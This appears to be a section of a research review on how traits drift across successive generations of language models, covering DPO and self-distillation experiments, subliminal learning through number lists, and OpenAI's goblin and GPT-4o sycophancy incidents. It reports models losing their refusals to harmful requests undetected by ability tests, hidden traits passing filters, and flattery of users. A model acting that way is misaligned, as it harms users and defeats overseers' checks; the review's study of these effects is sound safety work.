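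The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high as traits grew. They fell sharply in three of the lucky runs, all with low β and at least 120 pairs per round. The team also estimated how many plausible next tokens the models had at each point in a reply. This number rose along with the trait, so the models hadn't settled on one stock answer. It dropped only in the three runs that lost coherence.

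Average sentence length, measured in characters, did fall sharply by the fourth round in the example the team examined. A blissful model comforted a user with a long run of short sentences such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Roe and colleagues treat the shortening as a subtle loss of quality. It could also be a second trait that the loop magnified, if the seeded model's sentences were already slightly shorter than the initial model's.

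### Carry-over and preference training apart

To test whether DPO was enough on its own, the team repeated the experiment with restarts. The lucky and misanthropy scores then stayed near the initial model's level. Using a constant learning rate instead of a declining one raised the lucky score slightly. When the team also used 600 pairs per round, the score still stopped rising after the second round. Higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent models with little of the trait.

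The team also tested carry-over without preferences. They trained one Qwen3-4B model repeatedly on its own free-form documents and found no significant growth. They then tried carry-over SFT on chat replies for hopelessness, which grew in some runs. When they reran those settings from the original seed models, hopelessness grew about as often as it had with restarts.

| Training method | With restarts | With carry-over |
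|---|---|---|
| SFT on chat replies (hopelessness, reruns from the original seed model) | Grew in 20 of 30 runs | Grew in 16 of 30 runs |
| SFT on documents | Grew in 12 of 270 runs | No significant growth |
| DPO with the newest model preferred | Flat, or a small early rise | Grew in most settings |

The difference between 20 and 16 could easily be due to chance. With retrained seed models, hopelessness did not grow in any of the carry-over runs, nor did it in the restarted runs. Carry-over SFT was thus as erratic as restarted SFT, which the zero-gradient identity would lead us to expect.

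Traits grew reliably only when training used preference pairs and each generation kept its predecessor's weights. The preference pairs shifted the model in the same direction each time, and keeping the weights let those shifts accumulate. The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and a perfectly consistent preference. Real users' choices vary, so the shifts would be weaker if a company trained successive models on them, and would depend on how closely a trait correlates with what users like.

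Restarts don't stop every kind of drift, since strong selection can outweigh them. Even so, Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. A restart also loses useful improvements stored in the weights, unless the developer can teach them again from data. The team suggests alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset, but did not test this. They would watch for traits that human graders tend to reward, such as flattery, exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

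### Self-distillation and the extra cue

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found drift in recursive self-distillation, which involves no preferences. The teacher's extra context was a short cue, and each updated student became the next teacher.

At position t in a reply, let p be the probabilities that the student assigns to the next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. Let q be the probabilities that the same model assigns when it also sees the cue. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a · log(a/b), measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The study uses two losses:

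on-policy loss = average, over replies written by the student, of Σ KL(p ‖ q)

off-policy loss = average, over replies written by the teacher, of Σ KL(q ‖ p)

Each sum runs over the tokens of the reply. In the on-policy version, the student answers without the cue, and its prediction for each token is compared with the teacher's. In the off-policy version, the teacher answers with the cue, and the student learns to predict that answer without it. Both versions hold q fixed while computing the update, so that the update moves the student towards the teacher and doesn't train the teacher to ignore the cue.

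If there is no cue, p and q are the same at every position. Both losses and their gradients are then zero, even for a single reply, unlike in SFT on a model's own text. Any initial change in the model must therefore come from the cue.

Even an irrelevant cue can make the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that had seen different extra text while working on maths problems. When the teacher had seen the correct solution, its preferred next token differed from the student's at 6.7% of positions, averaged over ten models. The figure was 5% when it had seen the solution to an unrelated problem.

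In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model using a teacher that was shown solutions to problems. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 28% to 45% when the teacher saw the correct solutions, and to 56% when it saw solutions to other problems.

One of their controls does not fit the argument well. A 4-billion-parameter student fell from 23% to 1% on the same competition when the teacher, like the student, was given only the problem. The experiment used a clipped loss, which limits the contribution of each possible token. Such a loss can be lower when the student's predictions are far from the teacher's than when they match, and this may have caused the drop. The rule that the student does not change without a cue can be relied on only for the unclipped losses above.

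### A change of manner that the loss permits

Self-distillation can also change how a model expresses itself. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps" in a reasoning model's answers to maths problems. The model used about 183 of them per answer without seeing the solution, and about nine when it could see the full solution.

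Training the model on 800 correct, confident answers lowered its accuracy on a competition from 55% to 20%. After training on 800 correct but hesitant answers, its accuracy was 51%. The student had learned to imitate the confidence of a teacher that had the answer, but it did not have the answer itself. The usual training objective does not penalise this change, because every training example was correct.

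These experiments each ran a single round of training, so they don't show whether a trait grows over generations. In their on-policy experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the teacher frozen because that worked better than updating it along with the student. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the teacher change during training.

### From refusal to compliance

The training set consisted of only 20 harmful requests, written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The main models were Qwen3 and Phi-4, each with 14 billion parameters, and both initially refused these requests or answered them safely. The team tried three fixed cues: "Excellent", "I like Owls" and "Do not help with my request". The last was a control that should strengthen refusal. Before training, adding the other two cues to a prompt did not make the models comply with harmful requests more often.

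The team tested the trained models on two other sets of harmful requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, and a judge model labels each response as a refusal or as compliance. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is. The two models already complied with some SORRY-Bench requests at the start.

The off-policy version with "Excellent" had the strongest effect, raising compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. The on-policy version had smaller effects, with compliance between 47% and 57% for "Excellent" and 73% for "I like Owls" on Qwen3. StrongREJECT scores rose too. With the control cue, misalignment stayed about the same or fell.

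The researchers then replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen model. It praised the answers or stated a harmless preference about style, and was instructed to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. However, the on-policy user had to praise whatever it received, including compliance once Qwen3 began to comply, so its feedback was neutral only at the start.

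The effect grew with model size. Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly less compliant, while compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. Larger models respond more strongly to added context, which may give the training a stronger signal. They also started with lower compliance, which left more room for it to rise.

Tests of ability did not reveal the misalignment. The misaligned models scored as well as before on grade-school mathematics and on a test of following explicit instructions, such as limits on length or format.

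### Why the teacher has to move

Two controls link the effect to recursion. When the team trained the initial models by SFT on the first teacher's 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly. When they ran the off-policy version with the teacher frozen at its initial weights, compliance did not rise. The safe answers and the cue were therefore harmless when the training target was fixed.

When each student becomes the next teacher, the teacher stays the same distance ahead of the student. Suppose that a cue raises the odds of some opening phrase by 10%. With a frozen teacher, the student's odds of using the phrase stop rising once they have gone up by 10%, because the student then fully matches the teacher. If the student becomes the new teacher, the cue raises the odds by another 10%, and after 50 such steps a phrase that began 1% of replies would begin 54% of them.

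This arithmetic explains how a small shift can become large, but not why the shift leads to compliance. The cues did not make the models more compliant when first added to a prompt, so repeating their initial effect should have left compliance unchanged or lowered it. Either the effect of a cue changes as the weights change, or the cue changes something that doesn't show up in the compliance rate at first.

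Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They found that the trained models differed from the initial ones mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. The usual refusal opening might become slightly less likely without changing any answer until these small losses add up. Li and colleagues also found, on maths problems, that the teacher and student differ most near the start of a reply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and it doesn't yet predict which cues are dangerous.

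### How much the headline figures show

The reported figures are peaks. For each setting, the team discarded checkpoints where more than 5% of answers were broken text, then chose the remaining one with the highest combined misalignment score on a separate set of questions. Longer training eventually produced models that repeated the cue or wrote nonsense. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary point might see a smaller rise or an obviously broken model. But the team applied the same selection rule to the control cue, so the rule alone can't explain the difference between the cues.

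"Recursive" also means something different in this study than in a lineage, because the model changed after every reply and each change updated the teacher. The strongest Qwen3 result came after six passes through 20 prompts, or 120 updates, which might all fall within one generation of an ordinary lineage. If a developer updated the teacher only once per generation, the opening phrase in the example above would rise from 1% to about 2.6% in ten generations. The study tested only a teacher updated at every step and a fixed teacher, not the cases in between.

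Mixing harmless prompts into the training set usually weakened the effect without removing it. When 15 of the 20 prompts were harmless, off-policy compliance reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4, though the on-policy Qwen3 model became safer than it was at the start. In preliminary tests, training only on randomly generated harmless prompts caused no misalignment.

The team could produce the effect with harmless prompts only by using a method that selected prompts whose updates were expected to favour compliance. But when they trained on the 20 harmless prompts the method ranked least risky, Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26% to 55% off-policy. This makes it doubtful that ordinary prompts are always safe for that model. The team also published no figures for the preliminary tests.

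Other self-training methods have weakened refusals too. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%, over 500 training steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined further as self-training went on. Neither result shows that a cue caused the decline, but both make it less likely that the loss of refusals is peculiar to two models and 20 prompts.

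### Two moving targets

In both carry-over studies, the training target was defined relative to the current model, so it moved further on each time the model reached it. DPO rewarded whatever distinguished the newest model from an older one, and self-distillation rewarded whatever the cue added to the current model. The drift mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues reset the student to its initial weights, and when Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher.

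The direction of drift is easier to predict with DPO, because a developer can compare the chosen and rejected replies before training and measure how they differ in flattery, length or gloom. In self-distillation, comparing the first model's replies with and without the cue would have shown no increase in compliance, which would have been falsely reassuring.

The two kinds of drift also leave different things intact. The DPO models' coherence scores stayed fairly high while their sentences got shorter, which measuring sentence length would reveal. The self-distilled models could still do mathematics and follow instructions, but they lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Only a test with such requests would have revealed this loss, and it would have to be repeated during training because the same models had passed it at the start.

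## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

In most of the chains described so far, a developer could have found the trait by reading the training text, where it appeared as gloomy advice or right-leaning news. A model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Because of this effect, a successor may acquire a trait even after a filter has removed every mention of it.

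### A preference in a list of numbers

In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher was a model whose system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation) gave it a preference, such as a love of cats. The researchers asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every reply that contained anything else. Vo and colleagues report that this removed 23% to 38% of the replies. The student, another copy of the same model without the instruction, trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, such a student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", in an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026). They note that the effect is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but inconsistent in open models.

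*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that it is puzzling for the preference to pass through sampled tokens, which reveal only one choice at each position. Some transfer would be unsurprising if the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, because these reveal a great deal about the teacher.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. A simplified derivation shows why it holds. Let the teacher be the starting model after a small change δ to its weights. Its outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by η JᵀJδ,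 where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change came from one small step of training on praise of cats, then to a first approximation the student's step can't make the student worse at praising cats. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers.

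The theorem allows the transfer to be zero. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher whose preference comes from a system prompt, since that teacher has the same weights as the student. It assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the experiments use sampled and filtered text.

The guarantee also covers only the first step of training, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first step in a small network with 13 outputs, ten for handwritten digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits and the student only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student still recognised an average of 55% of digits, compared with 10% by chance.

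On average, 78% of the student's training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore transfer a skill if it lasts for enough steps, at least in a network this small.

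The theorem gives no guarantee for models with different starting weights, and early attempts at transfer between different models mostly failed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that such transfer is possible but much weaker. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. It happened in 19% of runs when the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in a different order, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

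Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training lists with a random draw, preserving only the teacher's overall number frequencies. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. A developer who changes the base model partway through a lineage would probably greatly weaken a hidden trait, but can't count on removing it.

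### Ten generations of owls

These experiments all stop after one round of training. Vo and colleagues ran the first test that spanned many generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 answers that all named the owl. Each of these teachers continued 30,000 number lists, and a filter kept only the replies made up of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on those replies and then wrote the lists for the next generation, so only the teachers trained on text about owls.

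The researchers asked each model 20 new questions, such as which animal a podcast should cover, three times each and counted the answers that contained the word "owl". The three teachers named it every time. The rate was 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) after ten. The original model never named an owl in 300 answers. A human rater who didn't know which model had written each answer agreed with the word count on all 340 answers checked.

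The first drop isn't comparable with the later ones, because the teacher learned from words and every later model learned from numbers. After that, the preference faded more and more slowly. Each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous generation's rate up to generation five, and 93% from then on. Visible traits in restart chains also mostly faded or held steady.

Vo and colleagues selected two of the three lineages because an unusually large share of their teachers' replies passed the filter. The lineage they had specified in advance ended at 20%, between the other two at 18% and 25%, so the selection probably didn't create the persistence. But it does obscure how often a lineage fails at the start. Eight teachers trained with the same recipe and different random seeds all named the owl in every answer. For six of them, 61% to 96.5% of their number replies passed the filter, but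 for the other two only 1.5% and 2.3% did, because they mostly answered with text.

The team ran a lineage from the teacher at 1.5%, which left only 444 lists to train on, and its students did not pick up the preference. To test whether the amount of data was to blame, the team trained new students on 444 lists from a successful teacher. These students picked up almost none of the preference. On an earlier set of questions, they named the owl in 3.9% of answers, compared with 2.5% for the original model and 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists.

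Filtering out data that shows a trait may also select for models that have the trait but do not show it in the filtered task. In the two adapter variants of the experiment, the teachers mentioned owls in 83% and 72% of their number replies, and the filter removed most of what they wrote. A teacher that keeps the trait out of its number replies passes on far more data.

### Reading the trait from the activations

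Answers are only one sign of a trait. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Vo and colleagues used these to build a second measure, a probe, from the average difference between the owl teachers' activations and the original model's on a separate set of questions. This difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. With h for a model's activations at the end of a question, the score is

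probe score = v · [ h(student) − h(original model) ]

The score measures how far a student has moved from the original model in the direction the teachers moved. To avoid testing a lineage against itself, the team built each lineage's direction from the other two lineages' teachers. They then divided each student's score by the score of its lineage's own teacher.

| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
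|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming an owl, usual system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score relative to the teacher, usual system prompt | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Answers naming an owl, empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |

The probe score fell much less than the behaviour did. From generation one onwards it closely followed a power law,

probe score ∝ (generation number)^(−0.11)

Under this rule, each doubling of the number of generations lowers the score by about 7%. A curve fitted to generations one to seven predicted scores of 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three. The measured scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the curve continued, the score would still be 0.51 at generation 30 and 0.45 at generation 100.

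That extrapolation depends entirely on the shape of the curve. Over generations five to ten, the score lost an average of 1.5% per generation. If that rate continued, the score would be about 0.15 at generation 100. The simple Bayesian account predicts a constant percentage loss, but the measured curve doesn't show one. The two could be reconciled if the shift consists of many components, each losing its own constant percentage per generation. The fastest-fading components would disappear first, so the total would fade more and more slowly.

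The behavioural scores are even less conclusive. A curve that falls steadily to zero and one that levels off at 23% both fit them fairly well. At generation ten the two curves predict rates of about 22% and 25%, a difference too small to detect with 180 answers. By generation 30 they predict about 3% and 23%. The levelling curve fits slightly better by a standard statistical criterion, but the last measured rate is already below its floor. Vo and colleagues treat the floor as a hypothesis.

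### When the system prompt disappears

Every student had been trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, which gives the model's name and describes it as a helpful assistant. When Vo and colleagues replaced this prompt with an empty one, the students at generation ten named owls in none of their 180 answers, but the probe score was still positive on all 20 questions, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' values. With a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT, the students named owls in 3 of 180 answers. Counting owl answers can still detect the preference without the standard prompt, since the teachers named owls in 80% of their answers.

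However, a positive score doesn't show that the shift is about owls, because the students also scored positive on a decoy direction that the researchers built by comparing two sets of questions about dolphins. Even the lineage that never acquired the preference scored 15% to 18% of its teacher's value under the standard prompt. A control lineage whose first model had no owl training scored close to zero.

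Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes, provides stronger evidence. Vo and colleagues measured the average shift between a generation-ten student and the original model under the standard prompt, then added it to the original model. At the strongest reported setting, the original model named owls in 21.1% of answers with the standard prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. Adding shifts from the two control lineages produced no owl answers with either prompt. Steering with the decoy never raised the rate above 1.3%.

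The shift is therefore enough to produce the preference even where the student doesn't express it on its own. But the added shift was large, about 93% of the usual length of the activations at that layer. Under an empty prompt, the students' own shift was only about 30% of its size under the standard prompt. The test doesn't show that a student under the empty prompt would name owls without outside intervention, or that it would pass the preference on if it wrote its lists under that prompt.

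The owl preference was also unusually strong, and it was harmless. A milder trait might be lost in the first generation, and nobody has tested whether a hidden harmful trait persists across successive generations. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues trained students of steered teachers on benign data and then tested them on harmful requests, but they did only one round of training.

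### Adapter artifact or steering vector

The owl experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the size of the addition. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Whether hidden traits matter in larger training runs depends partly on whether they need this restriction.

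Nief and colleagues found that as they increased the rank of the LoRA adapter used to train Qwen2.5-7B, transfer of a trait rose and then fell. The original model expressed a preference for wolves in 9% of its answers. After training, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank that produced the most transfer depended on the animal, and transfer disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter.

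Their experiments also help to explain why the owl students did not show their preference under an empty prompt. Wolf students trained under the standard Qwen prompt chose wolves in at most 13% of answers when the prompt was empty. In students with other preferences, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. Switching it off only at that word removed most of the effect. The students had apparently associated the preference with a word that was present throughout their training.

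Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the transfer differently. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a single direction added to its activations. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers acquires a similar direction, which also affects what it says about animals. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the animal preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of the preference.

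This account predicts which traits can pass. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that the ones they could produce by steering were mostly the ones that students acquired. The four that steering couldn't produce in Qwen didn't transfer at all. Directions for happiness, pirate talk and concise replies also passed through training data, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to favourite animals. If a direction steers the model well, the model probably already represents that trait clearly, as it would many ordinary traits of manner.

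Like the other team, Blank and colleagues found no transfer of the preference when they trained all the weights of three models. They conclude that the student still acquires some of the teacher's direction, but too weakly to notice. On this steering-vector account, a stronger direction or more data might make the effect visible, whereas the artifact account implies little risk for a developer who trains all the weights.

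Newer results suggest that the effect does not require adapters. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, but with a much higher learning rate than usual. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that favored cats produced cats more often than the original model did, even when all the students' weights were trained. The increase was nearly as large in students with rank-256 adapters as in those with rank-8 adapters.

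Some of the disagreement may come from tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the best learning rate depends on the rank, so it tunes the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. If every run used the same learning rate, the effect of poor tuning could be mistaken for an effect of rank. Vo and colleagues had a similar problem. Their rank-64 version seemed to lose the owl preference, but when they held the number of examples fixed, changing the student's adapter made no clear difference, while changing the source of the lists did.

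Full fine-tuning probably weakens hidden transfer in many settings but doesn't rule it out. Nobody has trained successive generations of models this way, so there is no curve for it like the one for owl preference. The training signal may matter as much as the number of trainable weights. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with less training when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. A few hundred different texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Developers increasingly train smaller models on larger models' probabilities.

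### Arriving as a different trait

A hidden preference may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of a teacher that preferred wolves often named the wolverine, and that students of one that preferred dragonflies often favored bees. Counting only how often students name the teacher's preferred animal would miss these changes.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this systematically. They gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to love, trained students on unrelated output, and then measured how much more likely each of the 30 possible answers had become. For a teacher's trait z and a student's answer z′, they computed

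transfer(z, z′) = average over questions of log( p after training(z′) / p before training(z′) )

The numbers carry a specific preference, but imprecisely. The teacher's own trait gained most in 222 of 900 cases, about seven times as often as it would if all 30 answers were equally likely to gain most. In the other 678 cases, another answer gained more. Often it was a closely related one, as when students of an emerald-loving teacher gained more for green than for emerald.

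A student can still shift most toward a trait related to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. The student of a teacher that preferred vermilion was only 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and over 50,000 times as likely to answer "red". These ratios exaggerate the change for answers that were initially very rare. Zhao and Zhong also compared the final probabilities directly and found that related answers were often more likely than the teacher's preferred one.

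If the same thing happened in a lineage, a test for vermilion would show decay while a preference for red took hold. The next model would then learn from a teacher that prefers red, and the lineage could settle on red. The original trait would not reveal the direction of this drift. In these examples the common colour name prevails over the rare one, which looks like the pull towards the base model's habits. That pull must depend on which traits are related as well as on which are common, because the base model's most likely answer was blue, with 88.5% of the probability, and early in training blue became less likely under 29 of the 30 colour teachers.

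A loss that occurs under nearly every teacher may have nothing to do with the teacher's preference, so it also needs a control. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on output from a model with no special preference can shift such probabilities too. The probabilities often rose and fell during training, so a single test at the end could miss a change.

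Zhao and Zhong trained for only one generation, and each student began from the same weights as its teacher. The owl lineages are weak evidence that substitution happens over longer chains. Vo and colleagues found that 12 of 360 replies from generations five and ten expressed a preference for another species, compared with none of 960 replies from the original model, the teachers, the first generation and the control lineages.

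Some of this redirection may be predictable. Zhao and Zhong measured how a teacher's prompt shifted its activations, added that shift to an untrained student, and recorded which answers became more likely. Across 12 settings, the results' correlation with the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The method needs a list of candidate answers, so it can predict a move from vermilion to red only if red is on the list.

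## What has been seen in released models

Chatbot companies change many things between models and rarely publish enough to show which change altered a model's manner. The best-documented case of a habit that grew over several releases is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". The main account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026).

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can become that much more common and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the numbers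 alarming at the time.

A larger rise came with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. Users noticed it too, and one online discussion was titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

Most of the goblin mentions came from one setting. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality were to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world and undercuts pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the rate of mentions per reply was about 78 times as high with it as without it.

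OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, and looked at the reinforcement learning stage, in which reward signals score the model's replies. The company compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score replies with these words higher. OpenAI had wanted to encourage playfulness, but the reward also encouraged the creature words because the two went together in the scored replies, as the covariance term in the Price equation would predict.

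That explained the goblins in Nerdy replies, but they were also appearing in other replies, so OpenAI tracked both words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case, although training had applied the reward only with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to replies without the prompt.

Figures from actual use fit this less well. They suggest that the habit did spread, but very unevenly. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and only 64% with the default personality. They fell with Efficient and Professional. If the habit had spread equally across personalities, mentions with the default personality should also have risen about fortyfold. Other parts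 of training may have suppressed the word in ordinary replies, or the samples that OpenAI tracked during training may have differed from what users ask. OpenAI has not explained the gap.

GPT-5.5 provides the most interesting evidence for inheritance. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the GPT-5.4 count left out Nerdy replies. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

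The rise had some outside confirmation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post published in the days before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a service that lets people try many companies' models. Arena plotted creature words across successive GPT models and reported the same trend. It had given the models no instruction against goblins.

The blog's tests mostly failed to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. In real use, GPT-5.5 said it most and GPT-5.2 least. The author took the results as mild evidence against the theory that reward training caused the habit, and added a link to OpenAI's post when it appeared. The habit showed up in the metaphors the models chose while explaining something else, and a direct question about words doesn't call for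 a metaphor.

### Which parts of the loop OpenAI measured

OpenAI describes the spread as a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | Known, since OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
| Some of the rewarded replies contain the tic | Measured in the audit of rewards |
| The tic becomes more common in the replies the model writes during training | Measured with and without the Nerdy prompt |
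| Developers use model-written replies for SFT | Partly measured: OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but gives no count and doesn't trace the examples to an earlier model |
| The model produces the tic even more readily | Inferred from the later rise |

Only the last two steps would make this a case of drift over generations, because the first three can all happen while a company trains a single model. OpenAI says only that later training "can" spread or reinforce a rewarded tic, especially if developers reuse the outputs.

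The rise in GPT-5.5 may also have come from the faulty reward acting directly on the model, as it had on GPT-5.4, because training began before OpenAI had found the source of the goblins. GPT-5.5 could then have learned the habit with little influence from its predecessor's text. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train one version with only the creature examples removed and another with only the faulty reward removed. It has published no such comparison, so nobody outside the company can say whether the SFT step contributed most of the increase or almost none.

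In the SFT chains of Roe and colleagues, planted traits mostly held steady or faded. These chains can't settle the matter because, unlike OpenAI's training, they had no reward that favoured the trait.

### The remedies, and the models that followed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, so the company added an instruction to the prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

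PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" that left the cause in place. That is a fair criticism for GPT-5.5, whose weights still produced goblins whenever someone removed the instruction, and OpenAI published a command for removing it. The criticism applies less to the other two remedies, which act on the reward and the data. However, a word filter removes only the creatures on its list and leaves the tendency toward whimsical metaphors that produced them, so the model could start overusing another word instead.

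No goblin count seems to be public for any model after GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether the remedies worked. In August 2026, users noticed a different change, which was that ChatGPT was swearing more (TechRadar, *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*). According to Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), the swearing was unprovoked and occurred in ordinary conversations. It coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. The article suggests that new rules for the model's behaviour, together with its tendency to adapt to the user, may be responsible, in which case part of the change was deliberate and not drift.

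### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's manner had changed much faster a year before the goblin report. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company responded on Sunday by changing the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

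The post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

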